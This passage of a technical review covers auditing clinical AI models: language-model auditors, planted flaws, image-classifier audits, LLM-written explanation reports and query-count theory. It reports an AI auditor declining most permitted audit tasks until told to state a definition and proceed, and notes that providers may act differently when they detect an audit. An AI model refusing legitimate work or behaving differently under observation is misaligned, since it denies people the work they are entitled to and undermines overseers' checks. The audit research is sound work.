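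A script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. The script had large advantages over Astra, which had to work out its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing the three types of flaw, gave it a list of ten risk factors whose direction of effect is well established, and had it use the same measurements as the marking program.

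But Astra had help too, because the prompt defined a problem as one of the same three types. The study therefore doesn't show whether Astra would find a type of flaw that nobody had described, such as a score that is wrong only when a laboratory result is missing. If a hospital already knows what type of error it fears, a short script is probably the better choice. A language model would be more useful for finding errors that nobody has thought of, but the study didn't test this.

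### Too many reported problems

Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in total. The marking program could check 1,089 of them by querying the audited model. A report passed if the model's average behaviour showed the problem with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds, or if it matched the planted flaw. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
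|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

They drew up the last three categories after seeing the results, so the exact shares are less reliable than the overall failure rate. Still, most of the failures described something real. About four-fifths of all the reports described steps, and two of the four kinds of model make predictions that change in small steps by design. Astra listed an average of 19.0 problems for the boosted trees and 22.5 for the explainable boosting machines, but only 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

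When Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 cases. But a hospital doesn't know whether its model has a serious flaw, so it can't rely on the first item alone. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed was not in the model.

Suppose 10 of 100 hospital models had a serious flaw. At these rates, Astra would rank the real flaw first for about nine of the ten, but it would also rank some problem first for about 79 of the 90 models without one. Only about one in nine of the top-ranked reports would concern a serious flaw. If a program checked the top-ranked reports and discarded those that failed, the share would rise to about three in ten. The other remaining reports would describe real features of models without a serious flaw, and a clinician would have to decide whether those features mattered.

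Astra's lists of unexpected relationships were even less reliable as medical knowledge. A relationship that accurately describes the model can still be noise that the model learned. Of the 601 not-yet-established relationships that Astra read from the clean models, 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that the training data did not support, 33% of the rest held, about the same as for candidates from an ordinary statistical scan (30%).

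### Seeing the weights or being able to calculate

Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its formulas hardly improved, with a mean R² of 0.951 compared with 0.947 from queries alone. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier experiment also from November 2026, examined more thoroughly whether access to the weights helps. Liu and Yang trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some of the networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk of death that started to rise when a laboratory value passed 6. The laboratory values had no names, so medical knowledge could not help to identify the relationship.

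Astra was tested under three conditions, in which it received the weights as text with no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only predictions. Without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found a planted threshold all three times but an interaction only once. Astra explained in its replies that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it had approximated the network around one typical patient.

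With a calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of these attempts it had only the networks' predictions, and it did as well as when it had the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without a planted relationship.

One audit task was closer to a real clinical problem. Its flaw came from the training data, as many real flaws do, whereas the flaws in the stroke models were added to a finished model. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. Astra found this group in all six attempts with a calculator, including three in which it had only the network's predictions. A script took under a second but put the age limit at 70, so it identified only about half the group.

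The instructions also affected how often Astra declined a task. With no tools and only the instruction to answer the request, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, often because the prompt had not defined a normal risk. When Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible definition, state it and continue, it declined none of 24. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a model cannot do an audit, and auditors should publish their instructions with their results.

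These were small networks with simple planted patterns, and the data were simulated. The stroke study partly addresses these limitations, but it compared audits with and without access to the weights on only two models.

### GPT-4o without a calculator

A language model did much worse as an auditor when it had to do the arithmetic in text. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o to explain a smaller language model's predictions of whether a medical study's methods are rigorous. They used 200 texts averaging about 400 tokens each.

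GPT-4o could mask any tokens in a text and receive the new probability. It first masked each token on its own, then chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask in each of ten further rounds. Finally, it wrote an importance score for every token, in batches of 20. It had no tool for calculating the scores from the results.

To test the scores, the researchers masked tokens in order of importance and averaged the change in the classifier's probability. A higher average means that the explanation picked out tokens the classifier really used:

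| Source of the scores | Average change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | Queries |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | The model's weights |
| GPT-4o, shown the words | 0.029 | Queries |
| GPT-4o, shown only token numbers | 0.025 | Queries |

GPT-4o's scores were nearly unrelated to those from the other two methods. For example, it treated the word "pilot" as a sign of rigour, while the other methods and the human assessment criteria treated it as the opposite. Too few queries can't be the reason, because GPT-4o used one masked version of the text for each token and another 100 to 300 combinations, whereas SHAP needed only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per text.

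Zhou and colleagues conclude that current generative models are limited as standalone explainers of this kind, but their result supports a narrower conclusion about GPT-4o without a calculator. The model's prompt already contained the effect of masking each token, so a few lines of code could have performed plain erasure by subtracting the probabilities and sorting the tokens.

The calculator may not account for all of the difference in results between this study and the stroke study, because the studies differ in other ways. Astra is a much newer model, and it had 25 named inputs to examine instead of hundreds of word fragments. In Liu and Yang's tests without a calculator, Astra read weights instead of making queries. Repeating the GPT-4o study with the same model and a code tool would show how much the tool contributes. Until someone does, an auditor should use the language model to plan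 the queries and a program to do the calculations.

### Skin-cancer classifiers and generated images

Image classifiers are harder to audit than models that use tables because images have no list of named inputs to change. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to find out what five skin-cancer classifiers responded to (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two came from the consumer smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and the other three were academic models or reconstructions of them. The peer-reviewed version of the paper is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

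For each classifier, the auditors trained a generator to turn a photograph of a mole into two similar photographs, one that the classifier rated benign and one it rated malignant. The training penalised images that looked unrealistic or differed too much from the original. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs, without knowing which classifier each pair came from, and described the differences in their own words. If the malignant version usually had a darker mole, the classifier probably took darkness as a sign of cancer.

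Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier. Dermatologists treat it as a warning sign, and so did all the classifiers except one, which responded the opposite way on a type of close-up image absent from its training data. But the pairs also differed in ways that have little or nothing to do with the mole, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole photograph.

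Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, as saying that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training photographs happened to be on hairy skin. That would explain only some of the results, since hair was usually associated with the benign version in close-up images.

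The effect of pink tint is the best-supported finding because DeGrave and colleagues tested it separately. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images by a set amount, without using the generator, and recorded the change in each classifier's output. Making the images pinker shifted the output of DeepDerm, an academic classifier, towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera could therefore change a patient's result.

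This colour test needs only queries, but generating the images required the classifier's weights. To train the generator, the researchers needed gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and they computed these from the weights. Scanoma's Android app contained its model, so they unpacked the app, extracted the weights and rebuilt the classifier in software that could compute gradients. The rebuilt classifier's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. Some other developers refused to share their weights, so DeGrave and colleagues could not audit those models. Without the weights, they also could not have audited a classifier on a vendor's server.

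An auditor with query access could use part of the method by generating image pairs with an open classifier and keeping only those that also change the hosted classifier's score. This would show some of the features the hosted model uses, but would miss any that the open model does not use.

This audit had no planted flaw, so nobody can tell which important features the dermatologists overlooked. How often they noted a difference is also a poor guide to its importance, because a barely visible change can have a large effect on a classifier and some features occur in only a few photographs. They also could not separate a darker skin tone from poorer lighting, because the generator often changed both at once.

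The findings matter for vendors that explain their results with heat maps. A heat map can highlight the mole or the skin around it, but it cannot show that the score depends on the tint of the entire image. DeGrave and colleagues think heat maps would have missed most of the features they found. An auditor should therefore test colour and brightness even if the heat map is centred on the mole.

### A written report on a dementia prediction

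For some explanations, software first calculates attributions and a language model then turns them into a report for the doctor. Errors can enter at either stage. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured errors at both stages for patients who had not had every test the prognosis model expects.

Kamalov built the study's model, which predicts whether a person with mild memory or thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. He had complete records for 307 people and hid up to four items from the model: a brain MRI, a scan for the protein amyloid, an analysis of spinal fluid and a genetic test. He could then put a hidden result back and see how much the prediction changed. This provides a known answer without the need to plant a flaw in the model, at least for statements about how a missing test would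 change the prediction.

Before any language model was involved, 12% to 23% of the total attribution already went to tests whose results the model never received, depending on how the software filled the gaps. When all four test results were missing, the share was 28% to 45%. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. Part of it may be legitimate, because the absence of a test can itself be informative, and his measure can't separate that part from the error. The phantom share also depends on the reference. When the software filled gaps with average values and also used those averages as the reference, the share was exactly zero. With a sample of real patients as the reference, it was 18%.

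An auditor can run a similar check on the ImmunoScore by omitting an optional result and seeing whether it still appears in the list of contributing factors.

Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports from the attributions. Three were small open-weight models, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the strictest version, a program compared the claims in each report with the attributions and with the effect of restoring the missing tests, then sent any errors back for correction:

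| | No mention of missing tests in the prompt | Missing tests named | Fixed template | Template and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests acknowledged, open models | 47.9% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Right about whether a missing test would change the prediction, open models | 38.7% | 26.8% | 40.5% | 69.4% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.8% | 6.3% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Right about the direction of an effect, open models | 86.6% | 88.2% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

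Naming the missing tests made the open models much more likely to mention them, but didn't help any of the models predict how the results would affect the clinical model's output. They had no basis for such predictions, because the attributions describe only the current record, without the missing results. The open models usually wrote that a missing test would change the prediction. Across all their statements of this kind, the test changed it in only about 26% of cases, so always saying that the test would make no difference would have been right about 74% of the time. A vendor that wants to advise doctors on which test to order should run the clinical model with possible results instead of asking a language model.

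Checking did not improve the claims about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk, as the last row of the table shows. The program failed to recognise most of these claims, but by its own count they were almost perfect after checking. A doctor confirmed the annotations of 50 reports. In 27 of them, at least one claim contradicted the attributions or misstated a fact about the patient, and the program had flagged none of these 27 reports.

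Kamalov found this only by comparing the program with other judges. The figures in the last row come from two language models that read a sample of the reports. The models agreed well with the doctor-approved annotations on 24 reports, but one of them had drafted those annotations, so this is not independent confirmation. Anyone who builds an automatic checker for vendor reports should first test it on reports with planted errors, such as "raised" changed to "lowered", and count how many it catches.

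Claude Sonnet 5.5 made only two direction errors in 4,228 claims. This shows that it copied the attributions correctly, but doesn't show that the attributions were right. A report can match its table perfectly and still cite an amyloid scan that the patient never had as a reason for the prediction.

### A known answer for a vendor's explanation

None of these studies tests a commercial vendor's own explanation against a known answer. Liu and Yang had known answers, but they trained the models themselves and did not test any explanation that came with them. DeGrave and colleagues examined two consumer apps but had no known answer to check against. Kamalov checked explanations of a model he had built himself.

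A proper trial would need the vendor's cooperation, because outsiders can't plant a flaw in a hosted model. The vendor would set up test copies of its product, and an independent group would add flaws, as Liu and Yang did, and keep a record of them. The explanation software could then calculate attributions from the altered model, in which case the list of factors should reflect the flaw. Or it could calculate them from the original model while the patient's score came from the altered one. The explanation would then be wrong, and the researchers would know exactly where.

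For example, the group could reverse the effect of respiratory rate and test the sepsis patient whose rate was 63. If the software bases its explanation on the altered model, fast breathing should move to the list of factors that decrease the risk. If it uses the original model, fast breathing stays on the list of factors that increase the risk, even though changing the rate to 16 would now raise the altered model's score. Auditors who had only query access, and did not know which version they were testing, would have to say whether the explanation matched the score. The trial would measure how well the explanation reveals a flaw and how well the auditors detect a false explanation.

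The group would have to decide beforehand what counts as revealing a flaw. For example, if a flaw affects only patients who meet two conditions, a list of SHAP values can include both conditions but cannot show that they matter only together, as with the fever and the white cell count.

The trial should include small flaws and types of flaw that the auditors have not heard about, since Liu and Yang's study provides the least evidence on these. It would also need many more clean copies. With eight clean models and no false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would still reach 32%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 73 clean models, again with no false alarms. Copies of one product would probably not count as 73 independent models, for the same reason that Liu and Yang's 72 audits counted as 24, so several vendors would have to take part.

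Testing a chatbot that writes its own rationale requires a different kind of planted flaw, because researchers can't add a number to a written answer. The vendor could train a test copy to favour a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism whenever a note mentions a particular referring clinic. The researchers would first change the clinic's name to confirm that the preference existed, then count how many rationales disclosed it.

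If no vendor agrees, researchers can still apply a published procedure to their own models. For the ImmunoScore, they could train a similar forest of decision trees on public data, plant flaws in it and compute its SHAP values. That would test the explanation method but not the software that prepares each record for the vendor's model.

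## How many queries an audit needs and when query access is not enough

An explanation of one patient's score often implies a rule for similar patients. Suppose a vendor explains a sepsis alert by citing a respiratory rate above 30 and a systolic blood pressure below 90. A doctor will expect the model to raise the alert for other patients who meet both conditions. To test that rule, an auditor must query the model on such patients. The number of queries needed depends mainly on whether the auditor can choose the records.

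In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases an auditor needs when cases arrive at random. The number can be impossibly large, and they concluded that auditors need more than queries. An auditor who can choose the cases needs far fewer, but only under certain conditions.

### Regions, rules and locality

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a local explanation as a region R<sub>x</sub> around a patient x and a simple rule g<sub>x</sub> that should give the same answers as the model f inside that region. In the sepsis example, the region contains every patient who meets both conditions, and the rule is "always raise the alert". An existing method called Anchors produces explanations of this kind, in which the region is a range for each input and the rule gives one constant answer. LIME and gradient-based methods also fit the description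 because they approximate the model with a linear rule near the patient, though they don't state the size of the region. SHAP does not fit, since it is unclear what its region or rule would be. The results below therefore don't apply directly to the ImmunoScore's list of factors.

The model in this theory answers yes or no, for example whether to raise an alert. The local loss is the share of patients in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

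$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big]$$

Here x′ is another patient drawn at random from the population. If the model raises no alert for 8% of the patients in the region, the local loss is 0.08. The auditor then chooses a limit γ for an acceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of all patients whose explanations reach or exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr\big[L(x) \geq \gamma\big]$$

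An average of the local losses would be simpler, but it could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

Locality, written λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. A vendor could reduce every local loss to zero by shrinking each region to a single patient, but the explanation would then contain nothing beyond the prediction.

A low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. If nearly every patient with fast breathing and low blood pressure also has a raised lactate, the sepsis rule could match the model almost perfectly even if the model used only lactate.

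### Why small regions need many cases

In the audit that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse, the auditor receives n random patients, with the model's answer and the vendor's explanation for each, and estimates the explainability loss. The estimate may be off by up to ε₂, and the auditor may count an explanation as either above or below the limit γ if its local loss is within a fraction ε₁ of γ.

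They prove a lower bound on the number of patients. For any auditing procedure and almost any population, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong if

$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

where ε is the larger of the tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent of λ is close to 1, so halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of patients the auditor needs.

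They also prove an upper bound, which gives a number of patients that is always enough:

$$n = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\,(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2} + \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}\right)$$

The symbol Õ means that the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors. The auditor splits the patients into two groups and checks the model's explanations for the first group against its answers for the second. The first term is the number of patients needed for every region to contain enough of them, and the second is the number of explanations to check.

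The number of queries depends on λ because the auditor can check a region's rule only if the region contains a second patient. Suppose every region covers one patient in 10,000 and the auditor has 2,000 patients. About 82% of the regions will then contain only the patient whose prediction the vendor explained, and the vendor could have made up the rules for those regions without the auditor being able to tell.

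One extra case per region may not be enough either. Suppose an explanation is acceptable if it fails for at most 30% of its region. One vendor's explanations each fail for 20% of their region, so all of them are acceptable. Half of another vendor's explanations fail for 40% of their region and the other half never fail, so half are unacceptable. With one extra case per region, the auditor finds a contradiction 20% of the time for both vendors. Two extra cases per region begin to distinguish the vendors, because both cases contradict the explanation in 4% of the first vendor's regions and 8% of the second's.

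To prove the lower bound, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea much further. They construct two kinds of randomly generated model, one with about 50% unacceptable explanations and the other with slightly more. With both tolerances at 0.01, the higher rate is about 54%, and the auditor learns nothing about which kind of model it is auditing until at least 24 of its patients fall in the same region.

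The lower bound is a worst case. It guarantees that some model is difficult to audit, but a particular vendor's model may not be. Locality (λ) depends only on the smallest region, so one very unusual patient can make it tiny even if most explanations cover regions large enough to check. An auditor who can't check every explanation may still be able to check most of them.

### Three nested spheres

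Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a geometric example to show how small the regions can get. Each case has d inputs and lies on one of three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius. The model outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which separates yes from no with a flat cut.

They prove that for any case on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or the region covers at most

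$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of all cases. In a large ball, the spheres curve away from the flat cut. The cut then leaves many pairs of neighbouring points, one on each of two spheres, on the same side, and the rule gets one of each pair wrong. In a small ball the spheres are nearly flat, which helps the rule, but in many dimensions a small patch contains a minute share of a sphere's surface.

The proof assumes at least five inputs. The number of random cases per expected hit, meaning one case that lands in the region, then grows very quickly:

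| Number of inputs | Random cases per expected hit, at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 19,683 |
| 22, as in the ImmunoScore | 10 billion |
| 25, as in the stroke models | 280 billion |

With 25 inputs, the auditor would need over 30 times as many cases as there are people alive, just to expect one hit.

These figures are not estimates for a real clinical model. With 25 inputs, the radii of the outer and middle spheres in the proof differ by about one part in 2.2 million, and those of the middle and inner spheres by about one part in 1.4 trillion. Nobody measures blood pressure that precisely, and a sensible risk model would not reverse its prediction over such a small difference. At the other extreme, a single linear rule can describe a plain logistic regression with 25 inputs for every patient, so its locality is 1. The proof shows that tiny regions are sometimes unavoidable, but a hospital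 would need to know how often this happens with real models.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers routinely hold only in extremely small regions, because a map of the influential pixels in one photograph is unlikely to predict the classifier's answer for a different photograph. They argue from published examples and did not measure the locality of any explanation method in use. They also accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few inputs. A sepsis score is therefore a more promising subject for this kind of audit than a chest X-ray model.

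### Random cases and chosen cases

The theorems assume that the auditor receives random cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this assumption because they expect vendors to disclose as little as possible. For example, they imagine auditing an employer from the decisions and explanations it gave job applicants. A hospital that sees only its own patients' scores is in the same position as that auditor.

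An auditor whose interface accepts invented records is not. That auditor can create records inside the region and send only those, so there is no need to wait for random patients to land there. If n records come from the region and L̂ is the share that contradict the rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{L} - L| \geq \Delta\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\Delta^2}$$

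An audit needs ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740, queries for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the region, so it is the same for 5 inputs as for 500.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) had already proposed this check for Anchors explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg apply the same inequality to random cases that happen to fall inside a region. Neither paper reports the figure of 740 or the contrast with 280 billion; both are inferred from the formulas in the two papers.

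The vendor has to state both the rule and the region where it applies, but few do. A list of factors that raised one patient's risk doesn't specify how much another patient could differ before the list no longer applied.

The auditor also needs realistic cases. In the sepsis example, the auditor can easily set the respiratory rate above 30 and the systolic pressure below 90, but the other 20 inputs have to resemble those of real patients with both problems. If the auditor draws each value independently, too many of the invented patients will have a normal lactate, and the loss will be measured on a population that doesn't exist. Old hospital records can supply realistic cases if the region covers many patients, but if it covers one in 100,000, a hospital with 100,000 records will have about one such case.

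The 740 queries test only one explanation. Testing the explanations of 100 patients takes 74,000 queries, and the result covers only those 100 explanations unless the auditor chose the patients at random. Random cases can test many explanations with fewer queries, because the same patients can test many overlapping regions. Random variation in the model's answers also adds to the measured loss. If a chatbot departs from its usual answer 8% of the time, even a perfect rule will appear to fail for 8% of the region.

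An auditor who only wants to know whether a rule nearly always holds can use fewer queries. If 59 records from the region all agree with the rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails for less than 5% of the region.

### Using explanations to save queries

Yadav and colleagues instead ask whether a vendor's explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. They first define a property as testable through queries if it must be the same in any two models that give the same answer to every possible input. By this definition, queries can test whether changing the patient's sex ever changes an answer, but not the make-up of the training data.

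The main example is a test for whether a model is sensitive to one feature. Without explanations, the auditor can use the earlier test for recorded sex, sending random pairs of records that differ only in the feature being tested. If the model answers differently on more than 5% of such pairs, 59 pairs are enough to find at least one of them with 95% confidence.

With truthful explanations, far fewer queries can be enough. Suppose the model is a linear classifier and the vendor supplies the nearest record that would get the opposite answer. The differences between the two records are proportional to the model's weights. If the nearest low-risk record has a lower respiratory rate and lactate but the same age, the weight for age is zero, and the auditor learns this from a single query. For a decision tree, a natural explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the answer. Yadav and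 colleagues used data about credit-card defaults to audit a tree with 1,030 nodes for its use of the customer's sex. The audit took 54 queries on average with the paths, compared with 905 by random testing.

Anchors explanations help less reliably. In the worst case they provide no more information than the model's answers alone, but in an experiment on income data, typical Anchors explanations cut the number of queries by more than half.

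These reductions in queries are of little use to an auditor who suspects the explanations are false. The single-query result assumes that the explanation is true and that the auditor knows the model is linear, but the ImmunoScore averages 1,000 decision trees, so it is not linear. When the vendor is likely to give false explanations, Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring the explanations and testing random pairs. At a tolerance of 5%, this takes 118 queries, whereas verifying one Anchors explanation takes about 740.

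Verifying a "nearest record" is harder still. The auditor can easily check that the record gets the opposite answer, but must search all the closer records to confirm that none does. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling the closer records at random and starting again with a smaller distance whenever one gets the opposite answer. They acknowledge that this does not always work well.

### Average errors and worst cases

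The calculation with 740 queries measures how often a rule fails, but not how badly. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) analysed the worst case for an auditor who chooses the queries in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They look for the largest box around the patient's record in which an explanation remains accurate enough everywhere. For example, the auditor might require a linear explanation to predict the risk to within five percentage points for every record in the box.

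The method samples records from a small box and compares the explanation with the model's answers. If every record passes, it tries a larger box, typically twice as wide. If one fails, it tries a size between the last box that passed and the one that failed. The search finds the region itself, so the vendor doesn't have to state one.

If Q is the number of records sampled and s is the share of the box where the explanation is almost as bad as at its worst point, then

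$$\Pr(\text{the sample misses all the bad records}) \leq e^{-Qs}$$

If the bad records fill 1% of the box, 300 random queries find one with 95% confidence. But when a model has many inputs, s, the share of the box that the bad records fill, can be extremely small. Suppose a model has 25 inputs, and its explanation fails only when every input is in the upper half of its range. Those records fill one part in 33.5 million of the box, and finding one with the same confidence takes about 100 million random queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also propose an adaptive search that sends more queries near the records where the explanation has done worst so far. This helps if the explanation gets gradually worse closer to the bad records, but not if they are isolated.

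The box can also contain combinations of values that no real patient could have, and a failure on one of them would make the certified box smaller than it needs to be for real patients. An auditor can reduce this problem by rejecting such combinations before querying the model.

### The dispute over access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with access to the model's parameters or training data. Casper and colleagues also call for access beyond queries, arguing that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, because queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Liu and Yang, by contrast, argue that a routine audit like theirs would not require a vendor to disclose its weights, since their language model audited small clinical networks as well without the weights as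 with them.

The theorems about random cases are a weak argument for demanding access to a model's weights. They show that results from ordinary patients can be inadequate for an audit, but auditors avoid much of this difficulty if they can submit invented records, and the vendor can allow that without revealing the model. Casper and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that auditors can miss rare failures even when they choose the queries.

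Liu and Yang's evidence comes from small networks that they could query freely. They also describe a separate study in which a language model with no tools and a limited number of requests did worse than one that read the weights. They infer that the query and calculation budget matters more than whether the auditor can see the weights. If so, a vendor that allows only a few hundred queries could make a query-only audit much weaker without hiding anything else.

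Cen and Alur, who regard query access as the minimum for an audit, leave open when an auditor needs more. The answer depends on the claim:

| Question | What queries can establish | What weights add | What training data add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the respiratory rate raise this patient's score? | The effect of replacing it with a stated value | Little | A realistic replacement value |
| Does the model ever use recorded sex? | That it does, if one pair of records shows it | Sometimes proof that it does not | Little |
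| Did the vendor calculate the attributions correctly? | An approximate check, if the vendor states its reference | An exact calculation at no cost in queries | The reference patients themselves |
| Is the model wrong for some small group? | Errors in the groups the auditor tries | A more efficient search for errors | Groups with few patients or unreliable diagnoses |
| Why did the model learn a strange relationship? | Nothing definite | How the model computes it | Whether the same relationship is in the records |

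Weights are most valuable when the model has a simple structure. In a forest of decision trees, a program can list every input the trees test. If sex is not among them, the forest cannot use it for any patient, which no number of queries could prove. The auditor would still need the vendor's other code to check that the software doesn't use sex to estimate missing results.

The weights of a large language model don't allow such a simple check. Casper and colleagues describe how an auditor could test whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity revealed whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such adaptation than passing a set of test prompts. A hospital could ask for the same test of whether a diagnosis depends on the referring doctor's suspicion. Finding the suspicion in the model's internal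 activity would be less informative, because the model might represent it without using it in the diagnosis. Casper and colleagues call the methods for such tests imperfect.

The main practical weakness of chosen queries is that they require realistic cases, which training data would help the auditor create. The data would also let the auditor repeat the vendor's SHAP calculation with the same reference patients. But the auditor cannot tell from the data alone what the model learned, so queries are still necessary. Casper and colleagues recommend using such background information to decide what to test. If the records contain few children, for example, the auditor can start by querying the model about children.

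A provider may behave differently when it recognises an audit. This is one reason to have a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries, as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

A vendor can give an auditor access to a model's weights without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through an interface on the vendor's servers, or work at the vendor's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already do. In another arrangement, the auditor develops the tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the vendor then runs them on the real ones. For a forest of decision trees, the vendor could run the auditor's program and return only the list of inputs that the trees use.

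## Auditing a clinical AI vendor in practice

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis score like the ImmunoScore and wants to know whether its doctors can rely on the factors listed beside each score. The vendor has agreed to accept invented records. The auditor does most of the work before the first query, because an auditor who decides how to test the lists after seeing the scores can make almost any list pass or fail.

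### Decisions before the first query

The hospital first gets the vendor's claims into a form it can test. It asks which reference values the attributions use, since the same age can raise one patient's score and lower another's depending on the comparison. Suppose the vendor replies that it compares every patient with one fixed reference patient, measures contributions in score points and lists those of 3 points or more. The hospital can then write down three claims:

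- If the list says that the respiratory rate increased the risk, replacing the rate with the reference value lowers the score by at least 3 points, either on its own or when a related value is also at its reference.
- If a factor is not on the list, replacing it moves the score by less than 6 points.
- Changing the recorded sex never changes the score.

The second claim's limit is 6 points because, when two findings matter only together, removing one changes the score by twice its Shapley value. Removing a factor with an attribution just under 3 points, which the vendor correctly leaves off the list, could therefore move the score by almost 6.

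Next, the vendor identifies the versions of the model and the software that prepares each record, and agrees not to change either during the audit. The hospital checks this by sending all the unchanged records again on the last day.

The 200 records should come from patients like those the product is for, here people with a suspected infection who have had a blood culture. De-identified records contain realistic combinations of values, but the hospital's privacy office has to approve their use. Synthetic records mostly avoid that requirement but tend to lack the unusual combinations found in real patients. In either case, a clinician should check the edited versions. The main test uses records with all 22 inputs, so that the vendor's software has no missing values to estimate. Patients with complete results are probably sicker than average, so the hospital should separately test a smaller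 set of incomplete records.

A sepsis score has only one foil, the absence of sepsis, so the hospital only has to choose the replacement values. It uses the vendor's reference values for the verdict and can add a second set, such as typical values for its own patients, to see how much the results depend on the choice. For a chatbot, the hospital would also name the foils in advance. Extra foils require no extra queries if the chatbot chooses freely among all the diagnoses, because the same answers can be used for every comparison.

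The audit also needs two controls. The first is a factor known to matter, such as systolic pressure. The vendor calculates from the model itself how much the average score should fall when systolic pressure is set to its reference value, and the hospital checks that its own queries give the same figure. The second is a factor known not to matter, such as an invented record number. If changing the record number moves the score, something is wrong with the test, and the hospital has to find the cause before it judges the vendor's list.

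Finally, the hospital sets its pass mark. It might accept the direction of a listed factor if the 95% interval for the share of confirmed cases lies entirely above 85%. Recording and dating the pass mark before anyone sees a score matters more than the exact number.

### The query budget

With 12 factors, including the two controls, each record needs 13 versions: the original and one for each replacement. The total depends mainly on whether the model always gives the same output for the same record:

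| Design | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable score | 200 × 13 | 2,600 |
| Repeatable score, two replacements per factor | 200 × 25 | 5,000 |
| Labels only, 10 answers per version | 200 × 13 × 10 | 26,000 |
| Labels only, 88 answers per version | 200 × 13 × 88 | 228,800 |

The last row uses the sample size calculated earlier for detecting a fall from 92% to 77% in one patient. At one query a second, an audit of 2,600 queries takes 43 minutes and one of 228,800 takes over two and a half days. If the vendor allows 1,000 queries a day, the same audits take three days and 229 days.

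The design with ten answers per version is a reasonable compromise when the claim is about patients in general. For an effect of that size, the average over 200 patients would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points from random variation in the answers, but the hospital would learn very little about any one patient. A hospital that cares about individual explanations could instead collect 88 answers per version for 20 records, which takes 22,880 queries.

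These totals don't include repeats. For a repeatable score, sending the 200 original records again at the end adds 200 queries. When the output varies, the hospital should spread the repeats throughout the audit, so that an update halfway through isn't mistaken for the effect of a factor.

### From scores to a report

These results are invented, but they show how the pieces fit together:

| Test | Result | Reading |
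|---|---|---|
| Record number changed | No score changes in 200 records | Control passed |
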